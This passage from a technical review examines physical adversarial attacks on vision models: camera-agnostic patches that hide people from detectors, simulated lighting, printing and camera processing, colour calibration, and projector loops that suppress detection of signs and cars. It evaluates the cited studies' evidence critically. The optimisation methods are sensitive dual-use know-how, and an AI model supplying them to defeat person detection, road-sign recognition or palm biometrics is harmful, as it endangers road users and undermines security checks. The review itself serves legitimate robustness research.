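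For each raw image x, the researchers looked for a small change δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(f_i(x + δ), f_i(x))

Here f is the chosen processor followed by the classifier, each f_i is one of the other processors followed by the same classifier, and t is a randomly picked wrong class. L measures how far an output is from the desired one. The first term pushes the chosen system towards t, and the rest keep the other systems' outputs unchanged.

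The hardware processors provide no gradients, so Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each one. At first, the networks produced images that looked right, but their gradients were too inaccurate for the selective attack. The team had to train the networks further on altered versions of the images they wanted to attack.

The table compares this selective attack with an ordinary one that ignores the other processors:

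| Attacked processor | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: other hardware processor also fooled | Selective attack: success | Selective attack: other hardware processor also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 34.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |

To succeed on the targeted processor, an attack had to produce the chosen wrong class, while any wrong answer counted as success on the other processor. Even by this looser standard, the ordinary attack worked on the second processor only about a third of the time, although it was not designed to avoid causing errors there. Noise reduction seems to affect whether an attack transfers. Changes made for the software processor with a noise filter also worked on the one without it in 94.3% of cases, but only 40.4% worked in the opposite direction.

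Phan and colleagues call their method a "physical ISP attack", but they obtained the 92% by adding δ to the raw file after the camera had taken the picture, so it is not a physical result. Their lens experiment comes closer to a physical test because they showed the altered picture on the monitor and captured it through a real lens and sensor. They compared a commercial lens with a simpler acrylic lens they had made, using the same processor for both. Attacks designed for one lens succeeded in 90% of cases with that lens and in fewer than 10% with the other. The changes to the picture contained distinctive fine patterns, which the team thinks exploit the levels of detail that each lens transmits best.

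Both experiments made a separate faint change to each image, and in the lens test the camera and screen were fixed. A large printed patch should depend less on the processor. The results show how much a camera can alter the outcome when an attacker exploits the differences, but the experiments did not measure how often this happens by accident.

### A patch for unknown cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues tried to make a patch that works with any camera. They trained a network to imitate an open-source image processor with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. The optimisation alternates between changing the patch for 20 steps to hide people better and changing the processor's settings for 20 steps to make the patch fail. The final patch should work even with unfavourable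 settings.

The team printed the patches and photographed a person carrying each one with six cameras, taking 20 pictures per camera. These are the success rates against the detector YOLOv5:

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
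| T-SEA (2023) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| New method, no simulated processor | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| New method, random settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| New method, worst-case settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

The random-noise patch, a control of the same size, never hid the person, so covering part of the body can't explain the successes. The full method fooled the detector in 115 of 120 pictures, compared with 84 for the version without a simulated processor. This is a large gain, but only one patch was tested per version. Random processor settings gave no improvement. Most of the advantage over AdvPatch must come from something other than the simulated processor, because the version without one already succeeded in 70% of pictures.

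Woo and Lee cite this study as showing that differences between cameras can strongly affect an attack. The success rates are weak evidence for that. If a patch had the same true success rate of 70% on every camera, rates measured from 20 independent pictures per camera would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The six rates in the row without a simulated processor have a standard deviation of 11. Wei and colleagues have better evidence, though it comes from selected examples. In pictures of the same scene, the detector's confidence in the person with that patch was 0.92 on the Redmi and below 0.25 on the iPhone. They report that its confidence in people without patches stayed fairly stable across cameras.

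A camera's image processing can strengthen a patch as well as weaken it. The paper's own digital tests contradict its claim that such processing inherently weakens attacks. When nine patches, including the random noise, were run through four simulated processor settings, the success rate rose in 35 of the 36 cases. Some of the rise came from people becoming harder to detect, since the random patch also gained up to 8 points. Yet AdvPatch's lead over the random patch grew under all four settings, from 12 points to between 14 and 23. JPEG compression of the physical photographs also raised success, from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch without a simulated processor and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the one with random settings. For the full method, it lowered success slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%.

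The simulation models only part of a camera. It processes the patch before pasting it into a finished photograph, so it can't reproduce colour fringes where the patch meets the clothing, or any effect the patch has on the exposure of the whole picture. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they left out exposure time, aperture and the sensor's sensitivity setting.

Later work has taken up the idea unevenly. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes ProjAttacker, a method for projected patterns that also optimises through a simulated processor. *ISPCloak* itself adds realistic sensor noise and camera processing to AI-generated pictures so that deepfake detectors accept them, which has little bearing on printed colours. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses a much simpler camera model:

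x_aug = clip(α · transform(x) + η, 0, 1)

This scales the transformed picture by α, adds noise η and clips the result. It can imitate a change in brightness and some overexposure, but not demosaicing, sharpening or compression. None of these works repeats the six-camera test.

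## Simulating varied light, materials and cameras

Somebody who designs a placement rarely knows exactly which light and camera settings it will meet. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, deals with this by looking for the pattern p that minimises an average over simulated conditions:

E[ L( f( x′(p, x, t) ) ) ]

Here x is a photograph without the placement, t is a random set of conditions such as angle, print, light and camera settings, and x′ is the picture that the simulator makes from them. The loss L is high while the model f still detects the object, and E is the average over all photographs and conditions.

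Nobody can compute that average exactly, so software estimates it from samples. *CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of patches against systems that identify people by their palms, describes one optimisation step. The software takes a small batch of images and puts the current patch into each one. For every image it draws several random capture conditions, runs the model on the resulting pictures and averages the losses. It uses the gradient of this average to move each patch value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the values to the range 0 to 1. The next step uses new images and conditions.

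Shrestha and colleagues used only one image and one random draw per step. A single draw may produce a change that helps in dim light and hurts in bright light, but most such errors should cancel over their 3,000 steps. Rare conditions have little influence, because a light that makes up 1% of the draws comes up only about 30 times.

### Why the average picks a different placement

Suppose a placement's score is the amount by which it lowers the detector's confidence in the cup:

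| Placement | First light | Second light | Third light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An optimiser that simulates only the first light picks A, and one that averages over all three picks B. If the bare cup scores 0.97, A lowers the confidence to 0.07, 0.77 and 0.87 under the three lights, so it hides the cup only under the first. B lowers it to 0.47 under all three, which is just below the threshold of 0.5, so the cup stays hidden whichever light is used.

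The average can also mislead. If B scored 0.45 under each light, it would leave 0.52 and never hide the cup, yet its average would still beat A's. The ranking also depends on the weights, since A has the higher average if the first light occurs more than 47% of the time and the other two share the rest equally. Choosing what to sample therefore involves an assumption about where people will use the placement.

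Some researchers change the loss so that one very good result can't make up for several bad ones. Shrestha and colleagues count only the part of the model's response above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, A's 0.9 under the first light would count for no more than 0.47. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) optimise clothing over whole videos and give more weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident. Their formula would give A's three results weights of 0.10, 0.41 and 0.49 instead of a third each. Wei and colleagues' six-camera study takes the idea further by using worst-case processor settings.

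### How wide a range to sample

A range that is too narrow leads to placements like A. If the range is too wide, the optimiser gives up performance in likely conditions to gain some in conditions that never occur. Suppose a placement C scores 0.6 under each of the three lights but zero under a deep blue stage lamp, where B scores 0.4. Over the three lights, C averages 0.60 and B averages 0.50. With the stage lamp included, C averages 0.45 and B averages 0.475, so the optimiser selects B. If the placement is never used under a stage lamp, including one in the simulation has lowered the average score under the lights that do occur from 0.60 to 0.50.

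The best starting point is to photograph a grey card at the places and times of the planned physical test, record how much the brightness and colour channels vary, and sample from that range in the simulation. It is sensible to widen the range by an amount that reflects the size of the simulator's own errors.

Simulating a wide range of conditions is more useful for optimising an adversarial example than for predicting how often it will succeed. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, make this distinction for robots. Training on randomly varied pictures can help a network cope with an inaccurate simulator, but it does not make the simulator more accurate. If a placement succeeds 60% of the time in ordinary light and 10% in extreme light, a simulation that mixes the two equally gives a success rate of 35%, which is wrong for both.

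### Colours that change together

A common way to vary colour is to multiply each channel by a random factor, as Athalye and colleagues did with factors from 0.7 to 1.3. Sunlight, shade and ordinary bulbs differ mainly in their balance of red and blue, with green somewhere in between. If software draws the three factors independently, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so green falls between red and blue only a third of the time. The other draws give the picture a greenish or pinkish tint, which occurs in real scenes but in fewer than two thirds of them.

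The same draws leave out strong but ordinary tints. In linear values, factors from 0.7 to 1.3 can produce a red-to-blue ratio of at most 1.3/0.7 = 1.86, while the warm lamp (1, 0.6, 0.3) has a ratio of 3.3. Widening the range to include this lamp would also add many more unlikely tints.

A simulator can instead draw one number for how warm the light is, calculate all three channels from it, and draw a second number for how much of the tint white balance removes. Relative to green, the warm lamp's red, green and blue values are (1.67, 1, 0.5). If the camera corrects four fifths of this tint on a logarithmic scale, (1.11, 1, 0.87) remains. The picture then has too much red and too little blue, and the sizes of the two errors depend on each other. Zhou and colleagues vary the intensity, direction and colour temperature of their simulated light, and the colour temperature links the three channels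 in this way.

Independent factors are more reasonable for printing errors like those on the turtle, which can differ from ink to ink.

A change of light also affects the surroundings, so a cloud dims the orange square, the cup and the table together. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the random changes of light apply only to the decal, while the vehicle keeps the light it had in the rendered picture. The optimiser may therefore be given a dim decal on a sunlit roof. This prepares the decal for shadows and for prints that come out too dark, but a change of weather would alter the light on both the decal and the vehicle. Liu and colleagues apply their random changes to the whole picture, because a sensor records the patch and its surroundings together.

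### A fixed offset, a sampled print chain and a capture module

A simulated picture can look convincing and still lead to wrong predictions about a detector. The useful check is to compare the detector's output on simulated images with its output on photographs of the real placement.

One of the simplest simulations subtracts a constant from the patch's colour values. In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) altered patches to get past a defence that greys out the pixels contributing most to the answer "person". An altered patch worked as a file but failed in print. The prints were darker than the files by amounts that followed a bell curve with a mean of 30 on the 0 to 255 scale. They therefore simulated printing by subtracting 30 from every channel and blurring the patch slightly, and kept adjusting the patch until the simulated print also got past the defence.

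Subtracting 30 turns the orange (0.80, 0.40, 0.20) into (0.68, 0.28, 0.08). In linear values, the square keeps 70% of its red light, 49% of its green and 23% of its blue. This makes it more saturated, whereas the prints that Shrestha and colleagues measured had lost saturation. Subtraction also turns every value below 30 into zero, so different dark colours become the same black. It doesn't change the differences between brighter colours, so only the blur weakens the pattern there. Liang and colleagues used the mean of their bell curve but not its spread, so they tested each patch against one simulated print instead of many.

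The physical evidence is a single illustrated example, in which the printed patch failed before the simulation was added and succeeded afterwards. In digital tests, 28 of 50 altered patches got past the defence. The printed example shows that the method can work, but not how often, or whether the offset or the blur made the difference.

Shrestha and colleagues use a more detailed print chain, which draws a new combination of print and light for every optimisation step. They show seven random draws applied to their cargo marking, from which a reader can judge only whether the results look plausible. Both patches in their main comparison used the chain, so its contribution can't be determined from that comparison. They also took too few photographs of model vehicles to confirm the chain's predictions.

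Liu and colleagues did test their simulation by leaving it out. Their attack has three parts. One fits the patch to each palm image by adjusting its position, angle, size, contrast and brightness. Another, the radiometric module, randomly varies the brightness of the whole picture and adds sensor noise. The third is an extra loss that pushes the image's internal features away from those of the person's own palm. The table gives the success rates against three palm-recognition models:

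| Parts used | CCNet | CO3Net | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 57.6% | 35.8% |
| Radiometric module | 65.5% | 57.3% | 35.9% |
| Fitting | 97.4% | 97.5% | 89.5% |
| Fitting and radiometric module | 97.8% | 97.4% | 84.5% |
| Fitting and feature loss | 97.8% | 97.5% | 84.1% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

By itself, the radiometric module changed the success rate by less than two points. Adding it to the fitting lowered success against CompNet by 5 points, but adding it to the fitting and the feature loss together raised success against the same model by nearly 16. Liu and colleagues describe the parts as complementary, and they may be. But the table has only one figure per combination and no measure of how much repeated runs vary, so the swing on CompNet could be partly chance.

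The fitting brought by far the largest gain, but part of that gain may not carry over to a printed patch. In the digital test, software readjusts the patch's contrast and brightness for every new palm. An attacker can move or turn a printed patch but can't change its ink for each palm.

The physical test included only the complete method, so it doesn't show what the radiometric module adds in practice. Its criterion for success was also very lenient. Liu and colleagues took 20 photographs of each of ten people for each type of attack, and counted a person as successfully attacked if at least one photograph fooled the model. If the photographs were independent, an attack that succeeded in 10% of them would meet this criterion for 88% of people, and a plain sticker that caused errors in 5% would meet it for 64%.

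The palm study has a more basic limit for colour, because its models receive greyscale images. The researchers printed the patch in black and white and in five coloured versions meant to have the same grey values. Two colours with the same grey value in a file can become different greys under a warm lamp, because the lamp dims blue more than red. But the reported success rates combine photographs of both kinds of print, so they don't show whether colour made a difference.

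### Relighting a patch in a real photograph

A simulator can take its lighting from a photograph instead of inventing it, as Hingun and colleagues do for road signs in their REAP benchmark.

Signs suit this approach because their paints are standardised. Suppose a sign's white reflects 0.80 of the light in every channel and appears in the photograph as (0.40, 0.36, 0.30) in linear values. The light and camera together have multiplied the channels by (0.50, 0.45, 0.375). The same factors turn our orange from (0.604, 0.133, 0.033) into (0.302, 0.060, 0.012), which a file stores as (0.59, 0.27, 0.11). Because all three factors come from one real scene, their combination is realistic. The sign's black can show how much haze or flare the picture contains.

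Relighting corrects the largest error in plain pasting, but a tester cannot use the white paint to work out the gloss on a vinyl sticker or how the sticker would have changed the camera's exposure. Real backgrounds also make a picture look authentic even when the patch is the wrong colour. To check the relighting, a tester has to photograph the printed patch on the same signs and compare the model's output on those photographs with its output on the relit versions.

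### Predicting a camera's readings from the scene

Physically based rendering calculates the light instead of drawing random factors for it. It traces rays from the lamp to the surfaces and on to the camera, and multiplies the light at every wavelength by the reflectance of each surface it hits. Shading, shadows and bounced light then follow from the shapes and materials in the scene.

In *Validation of image systems simulation technology using a Cornell Box*, Lyu, Kripakaran and colleagues (2021) compared such calculations with photographs. Their Cornell box, a standard test scene in computer graphics, was a white wooden box with one red and one green side wall, two white blocks inside and a lamp above a hole in the top. They measured the lamp's spectrum and the coloured paper's reflectance, built the same scene in software, and predicted the raw sensor values of a Google Pixel 4a phone.

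The box suits a test of bounced light because its side walls tint nearby objects. The researchers moved a colour chart along the back wall and read the values of its grey patches. Near the red wall, the patches had more red relative to green, and this balance shifted towards green as the chart approached the other wall. The simulation reproduced these changes. The team reports that the simulated and real average values and noise agreed to within a few percent, about as closely as two cameras of the same model do.

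The agreement depended on some fitting. The published sensitivity curves for the sensor predicted the wrong colours, so the researchers corrected them with a matrix fitted to photographs of the chart under three lamps. In the box, they also multiplied the simulated values by 0.95 at one chart position and 0.75 at another, to correct a mismatch they attribute to the angle of the real chart. Each factor scales all channels equally and so can't correct the colour balance, which means the colour result still holds. The brightness result is much weaker, because the simulation did not predict the chart's brightness without a correction of up to a quarter.

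*Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, a follow-up by Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022), quantifies the bounced light. The ratio of green to red on the grey patches was 1.08 near the red wall and 1.28 near the green one, a change of 19%. In an ordinary picture file, that change would raise the green value of a mid-grey from 0.50 to 0.54 relative to red. The simulation again matched after the researchers rescaled its overall brightness.

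For the follow-up, the team also replaced a simplified lens model with one based on the manufacturer's data. The new model predicted the blur well, but it predicted that brightness would fall by about 60% from the centre of the image to a point near the edge, and the measured fall was about 70%. The researchers suspect that the tiny lenses on top of the sensor, which their model omitted, caused the difference. They used the measured fall in later calculations. They then photographed the colour chart under three lamps and from eight camera positions. The predictions were close to the measured values, but with more scatter than sensor noise could explain.

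These are predictions of physical measurements, which makes them much better than a simulation that only looks right, but they cover only the raw file. The researchers left out the phone's own image processing because it is proprietary, so white balance, sharpening and compression remain unchecked. The surfaces in the box were matte, so gloss is largely untested, and the researchers did not run a detector on the images.

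Computing time is another obstacle. Rendering one full-resolution picture took 15 hours on a computer with 40 processor cores. At that speed, 3,000 optimisation steps would take five years. A graphics processor and much smaller pictures would cut this to days, but the time needed still helps explain why most studies of patches simulate light more crudely.

### Which parts of a camera model matter

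Elmquist and colleagues asked how much of this detail a robot's vision needs. They built a simulated copy of the laboratory and camera used by a small autonomous vehicle that detects cones. They then changed one part of the simulation at a time and measured how much the detector's performance differed between simulated and real pictures, which is a better test of the simulation than visual similarity.

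When a detector trained on real photographs was run in the simulated room, leaving out the lens distortion did the most damage because it changed the shape of cones near the edge of the picture. Most other changes had little effect. Replacing 20 simulated lamps with one slightly improved the match with reality, even though the real room had many lamps.

Colour mattered more for detectors trained in simulation. The real camera's white balance was wrong, which gave its pictures a colour cast, and the standard simulation copied that cast. Removing the cast from the simulated pictures made them look more correct to a person, but a detector's performance in simulation then predicted its performance on real pictures much less well. For the remaining variants, the gap between simulated and real performance was still between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider too large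 to inspire confidence.

They repeated the study with street scenes from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* and real photographs of German streets. Matching the game's white balance to that of the photographs brought results closer to reality for a model trained on the photographs, but made them less similar for models trained on the game pictures. White balance therefore matters whether game pictures are used for testing or training, but copying its average effect doesn't always help.

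Sensor noise had little effect, even at about five times the estimated real level, and demosaicing had little effect in the laboratory pictures. These findings apply to simulated cones and cars, but may not hold for a patch with fine detail, which noise reduction or demosaicing could alter. Elmquist and colleagues warn that the parts that matter depend on the task. In both settings, a neural network that restyled whole pictures to resemble photographs improved the match more than any change to the camera model. A tester with limited time should therefore get the materials and overall colours right before refining the noise.

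### Rendered clothing and vehicles

Zhou and colleagues have some of the best evidence that a rendered test can predict a physical one. They designed patterns for a shirt, trousers and a hat, restricted them to printable colours, and used software that simulates how cloth moves to render a walking person seen from above. They then had the patterns printed on polyester, sewed the clothes, and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors.

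On average, the detector YOLOv3 missed the person in 94.7% of the frames in a simulated video and 86.2% of those in a real one. The gap depended strongly on the detector, at 4 percentage points for YOLOX and 28 for Deformable DETR. The share of videos in which YOLOv3 never found the person fell from 73.6% in simulation to 39.6% in the real world.

These rates are hard to interpret because the comparison has no baseline of a person in ordinary clothes. Detectors may miss people seen from steeply above, regardless of what they wear. In the digital tests, the weakest rival method "succeeded" in 7% of frames at a camera elevation of 40° and 53% at 70°, which suggests that the angle itself causes many misses. The researchers could not control the elevation precisely when filming, so the real videos may have been easier or harder than the simulated ones.

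More informative is a comparison of four versions of the outfit, each of which they simulated and made:

| Version | Frames missed, simulated | Frames missed, real | Videos without any detection, simulated | Videos without any detection, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Optimised for single frames | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| No hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
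| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

The simulation ranked all four versions correctly by the share of frames missed, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. It reversed one pair on the stricter measure, where the version optimised for single frames did twice as well as the one without a hat in simulation but worse on real people. All four versions include the varied lighting, so the comparison supports the simulation as a whole, and the modelling of cloth in particular, but provides little evidence about the lighting.

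Simulation did much worse with the car that Di and colleagues wrapped in film. It predicted that the camouflage would raise the miss rate most for RT-DETR, less for YOLOv8 and least for YOLOv5, but the order was reversed on the real car. Three detectors are too few to prove that the renderings were useless, and the team had to adapt the pattern to fit the car. Still, anyone using the simulation to choose the safest detector would have picked YOLOv5, which the real camouflage affected most.

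A stronger check of any simulator would be to record how it ranks, say, ten placements and then build all ten, including those it rates poorly. Building only the top-ranked placement can't show whether the ranking is right, and that placement's score is also the most likely to be inflated, because it was chosen for scoring highest.

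## Calibrating and optimising with real photographs

A tester can calibrate the overall colours in a simulation by printing a chart of known colours on the material that the placement will use, photographing it with the test camera in the test light, and averaging the pixels within each square. Software then fits a map from file colours to photographed colours and applies it to the placement before pasting it into a picture.

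Suppose two greys on the chart have the red values 0.2 and 0.8 in the file, and the photograph shows 0.25 and 0.65. The straight line through these points is

gain = (0.65 − 0.25) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.67

offset = 0.25 − 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.12

A file value of 0.5 should then appear as 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.45. File values of 0 and 1 appear as 0.12 and 0.78, so no file value can produce a photographed 0.9. An optimiser that doesn't use the map works with the full range from 0 to 1, but the photographed values cover only two thirds of it.

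The optimiser varies the file values, and the model receives the mapped values. As with the measured ink colours, the tester prints the file values. Printing the mapped values would apply the change twice, and a file value of 0.8 would come out as 0.55 instead of 0.65.

A line can be drawn through any two points, so two greys can't show whether the relation is linear. If a third grey at 0.5 photographs as 0.40, the relation is curved. The tester should therefore leave some squares out of the fit and check the map's predictions on them.

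### Gains, a matrix or a small network

The simplest map from file colours to photographed colours has six numbers, a gain and an offset for each channel. It corrects brightness, contrast and an overall tint, but it can't represent the effect of one channel's file value on another channel's photographed value. Suppose black appears in the photograph as (0.12, 0.12, 0.12) and pure red as (0.78, 0.25, 0.20), because the inks that make red still reflect some green and blue light. Both colours have a green file value of 0, so the map predicts the same photographed green for both, even though the actual values are 0.12 and 0.25.

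A 3×3 matrix M lets every output channel depend on all three inputs. With offsets b, it has 12 numbers, and software chooses them to minimise

Σ |M·cᵢ + b − qᵢ|²

where cᵢ is the file colour of square i and qᵢ its photographed colour. In the example, the matrix adds 0.13 times the red value to green. It suits changes of light and leakage between the camera's filters, especially if the tester works in linear values. It can't represent the edge of a printer's gamut, where file reds of 0.9 and 1.0 may come out as the same printed red.

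A small neural network can model nonlinear colour changes that a matrix cannot. *TRAP*, which concerns printed patches that redirect a robot arm, uses a network with three inputs, two layers of 16 units and three outputs. The researchers printed a colour board, photographed it under real conditions and trained the network to convert the board's file colours into the photographed ones. During optimisation, the simulator applies the network to the patch, then adjusts the perspective so that the patch appears to lie flat on the table.

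This network has 387 adjustable numbers. Each square of a colour chart supplies three measurements, so matching that count would take 129 squares. The 216-colour chart that Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned would be large enough. A standard 24-colour chart would be too small, and a network fitted to it could give badly wrong results for colours between those on the chart. *TRAP* doesn't state how many colours its board had.

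The evidence for the module is three pictures of the real scene, the simulated scene with calibration, and the simulated scene without it. The calibrated version looks closer to the real one. *TRAP* calls calibration critical for real-world effectiveness but reports no success rate without the module, so its contribution to the attack is unknown. The paper also doesn't compare the network with gains or a matrix, which might have done nearly as well under a single lamp.

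### Learning the change from whole pictures

All three maps treat each pixel separately, so they can't reproduce blur, paper grain or ink that spreads across an edge. In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to learn the whole change from digital file to photographed print. They printed 200 photographs, photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s, and trained two networks on the results. One network turns a file into an imitation photograph, and the other learns to distinguish imitations from real photographs. Training them against each other makes the imitations more realistic.

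Jan and colleagues compared the network's imitations with real photographs using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. Similarity rose from 0.37 with 50 training pictures to 0.45 with 200 and 0.46 with 300. In a separate test on 30 pictures, however, the real photographs had a similarity of 0.69 to the original files. If the two results are comparable, the original files resembled the photographs more closely than the network's output did. But the tests may have differed in picture size or alignment, both of which affect this measure, so it is unclear whether the network improved on the files.

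Their attack uses the network to convert the clean picture, and EOT then computes a change to add to the converted version, so the adversarial pattern doesn't pass through the network either. Jan and colleagues reason that printing and photographing do most of their damage the first time, so a picture that has been through a simulated round should lose less in the real one. When they repeated the real process four times, similarity to the file fell to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42, which fits their reasoning. The mean squared error fits it less well, because the second and third rounds each added about four fifths as much error as the first.

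Jan and colleagues report, based on more than 3,000 photographs, that their adversarial examples did much better than those of earlier methods and transferred well to other cameras and printers. If so, the method doesn't depend on imitating one printer's colours exactly.

In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) put the simulator inside the optimisation, so the adversarial change passes through it too. They trained two generative networks, Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, on 100 pictures of faces, printed on one Kyocera laser printer, scanned on one flatbed scanner and cut into nearly 5,000 small squares. Pix2Pix needs each square of the original file lined up exactly with its scan, while CycleGAN can learn from unmatched files and scans. The similarity to real scans was 0.84 for Pix2Pix and 0.87 for CycleGAN.

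Unmatched training is particularly prone to colour errors. CycleGAN trains a second network to turn scans back into files, and penalises both networks if a picture changes after passing through the two of them. A false tint that one network adds and the other removes passes this check, so only the network that judges realism can catch it. Purnekar and colleagues saw slight colour shifts and speckles after about 200 passes through the data, and changed the training to suppress them. Structural similarity is a poor measure of any remaining tint because it mostly reflects the pattern of light and dark.

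They tested the simulators on two tasks. In one, a classifier identifies the printer that produced a document, and the attacker has to reprint the altered document on that same printer, which restores the traces that the attack removed. In the other, a detector looks for a licence plate in a printed picture of a car. The success rates are for the printed pictures:

| Task and attack | EOT alone | EOT with simulator | Largest allowed change per pixel |
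|---|---|---|---|
| Printer, basic iterative method | 25% | 70% | 0.15, then 0.40 |
| Printer, Carlini–Wagner method | 20% | 65% | 0.15, then 0.40 |
| Licence plate, basic iterative method | 58% | 74% | 0.06, then 0.19 |

The last column makes the gains hard to interpret. Purnekar and colleagues allowed much larger changes when they used the simulator, and in the printer task the mean squared change to the files was about five times as large. A stronger pattern would probably have survived printing better even without the simulator. The comparison is fairer for the plates, where the actual change was only about 40% larger by the same measure, but the improvement is three pictures, from 11 of 19 to 14 of 19. Running both versions with the same limit would show what the simulator adds.

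The simulator was trained on scanner output, but in the plate test the researchers photographed the printed pictures with an iPhone. The simulator may therefore be useful for devices other than that scanner, though three extra successes are weak evidence for this.

### Optimising on the object with a projector

Biton and colleagues avoid simulation. After finding that their printed patches lost most of the effect they had in digital tests, they built a loop around a projector and a camera. The projector shows the current patch on the object, the camera photographs the scene, the detector scores the photograph, and an existing attack method uses the score to update the patch. The cycle repeats, and the last patch stays on the object as the attack.

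These are YOLOv3's confidences with printed and projected patches. The camera has two lenses side by side, and the two-lens figure is the higher of the two scores:

| Object | Printed, one lens | Projected, one lens | Printed, two lenses | Projected, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Car (33 cm model) | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
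| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

With one lens, the projected patches brought the scores for all four objects far below a threshold of 0.5. With two, the car and the cup stayed above the threshold and the plant was exactly at it. The lenses are about 12 centimetres apart, so a small change of viewpoint may be enough to recover an object. Biton and colleagues don't say whether they ran the loop again for the two-lens test. If they did, some of the difference could be due to the new run.

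Optimising with real photographs accounts for every error that stays the same from one photograph to the next. If a projected 0.5 always reaches the detector as 0.45, the optimiser doesn't need a model of that shift, because it uses the score of the real photograph. The same applies to the lamp's colour, the surface, the lens and a steady white balance. Printer gamut doesn't matter because no printer is involved.

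Scores still vary randomly between photographs. Suppose the score varies by 0.05 between photographs of an unchanged scene, and one version of the patch is better than another by 0.01. Even with 50 photographs of each version, the uncertainty in the difference would be as large as the difference. Outdoors, the scores jumped up and down during optimisation instead of falling steadily. The score for a parked car went from 0.95 to 0, and the score for a stop sign went from 0.95 to 0.39. Both final scores are readings from the last step of a noisy series, so repeated photographs of the final patch would be better evidence.

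### How much of the effect is just light

The table doesn't isolate the benefit of optimising in the scene because a projector, unlike a printed patch, adds light to the object and its surroundings. Measured by L2 distance, the projected patches changed the picture about four times as much as the stickers did. In a test on the potted plant, they also did better than digital patches. With one attack method, RetinaNet's confidence was 0.68 for the bare plant, 0.56 with the digitally pasted patch, 0.71 with the sticker and 0.48 with the projection. The projected patch also lowered confidence more than the pasted one on two other detectors. Closing the digital-to-physical gap would at best make a physical patch as effective as its digital version, so something else must have helped. Glare and more optimisation against the real scene are possible reasons.

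Biton and colleagues compared their patches with bare objects and stickers, but not with plain white light of the same brightness or a shuffled version of the projected pattern. Either control would show how much the model's confidence falls when a powerful projector shines on a cup without the adversarial pattern.

The surface matters because the projector's light has to reflect off it. With room light A, projector light P and reflectance R, a channel's reading is roughly

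C_k = (A_k + P_k) · R_k

Biton and colleagues ran the loop three times on each of six cups that differed only in colour. Confidence fell by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on the green, 46% on the orange and 45% on the blue. They conclude that lighter surfaces work better. Under the formula, the surface's colour also matters. A surface like our orange square reflects 60% of the projector's red light but only 13% of its green and 3% of its blue, so any pattern on it appears almost entirely in shades of red. Yellow absorbs mainly blue, so the pattern can still use red and green.

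The projector can't make a surface darker than it is under the room light alone. If a 6,000-lumen projector fills one square metre, it adds at most 6,000 lux. In a room lit at 400 lux, the brightest part of the pattern gets 16 times as much light as the darkest. In daylight of 20,000 lux, it gets only 1.3 times as much, and the pattern nearly disappears.

To test the conditions, Biton and colleagues ran the loop on the model car in all 81 combinations of three projectors, three levels of room light, three distances and three angles:

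| Condition | Values | Median fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Projector | 1,800 / 3,000 / 6,000 lumens | 7% / 9% / 30% |
| Room light | 100 / 200 / 400 lux | 13% / 11% / 9% |
| Distance | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 m | 0.7% / 16% / 77% |
| Camera angle | −20° / 0° / 20° | 11% / 45% / 6% |

Only distance had a statistically clear effect. The effects of the other factors are hard to judge because the results vary so much between distances. Biton and colleagues infer that the method is robust to room light, but the brightest light they tested was far dimmer than daylight.

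Greater distance usually weakens a patch, but here it helped the attack, probably because the detector was already close to missing the car. Beyond 1.5 metres, it didn't find the car even without a patch. The car in the comparison with stickers also stood at 1.5 metres, the most favourable distance for the attack. Distance alone doesn't explain the projector's success, since the sticker left confidence at 0.96 at the same distance, but the projector might have had hardly any success at half a metre.

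Each of the 81 runs produced a separate patch for one set of conditions. The runs show where the loop can find a working patch, but they don't show whether that patch keeps working after somebody moves the camera or switches on a lamp. The optimiser doesn't account for conditions that are absent from its photographs, and it may even exploit a reflection that exists only from one position. A projector also can't follow a moving object, and a bicycle has too little surface to project on. A patch made for one detector doesn't always affect another. The patch that stopped YOLOv3 from detecting the stop sign didn't lower the confidence of RetinaNet, SSD or Faster R-CNN.

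### Showing patches on a screen

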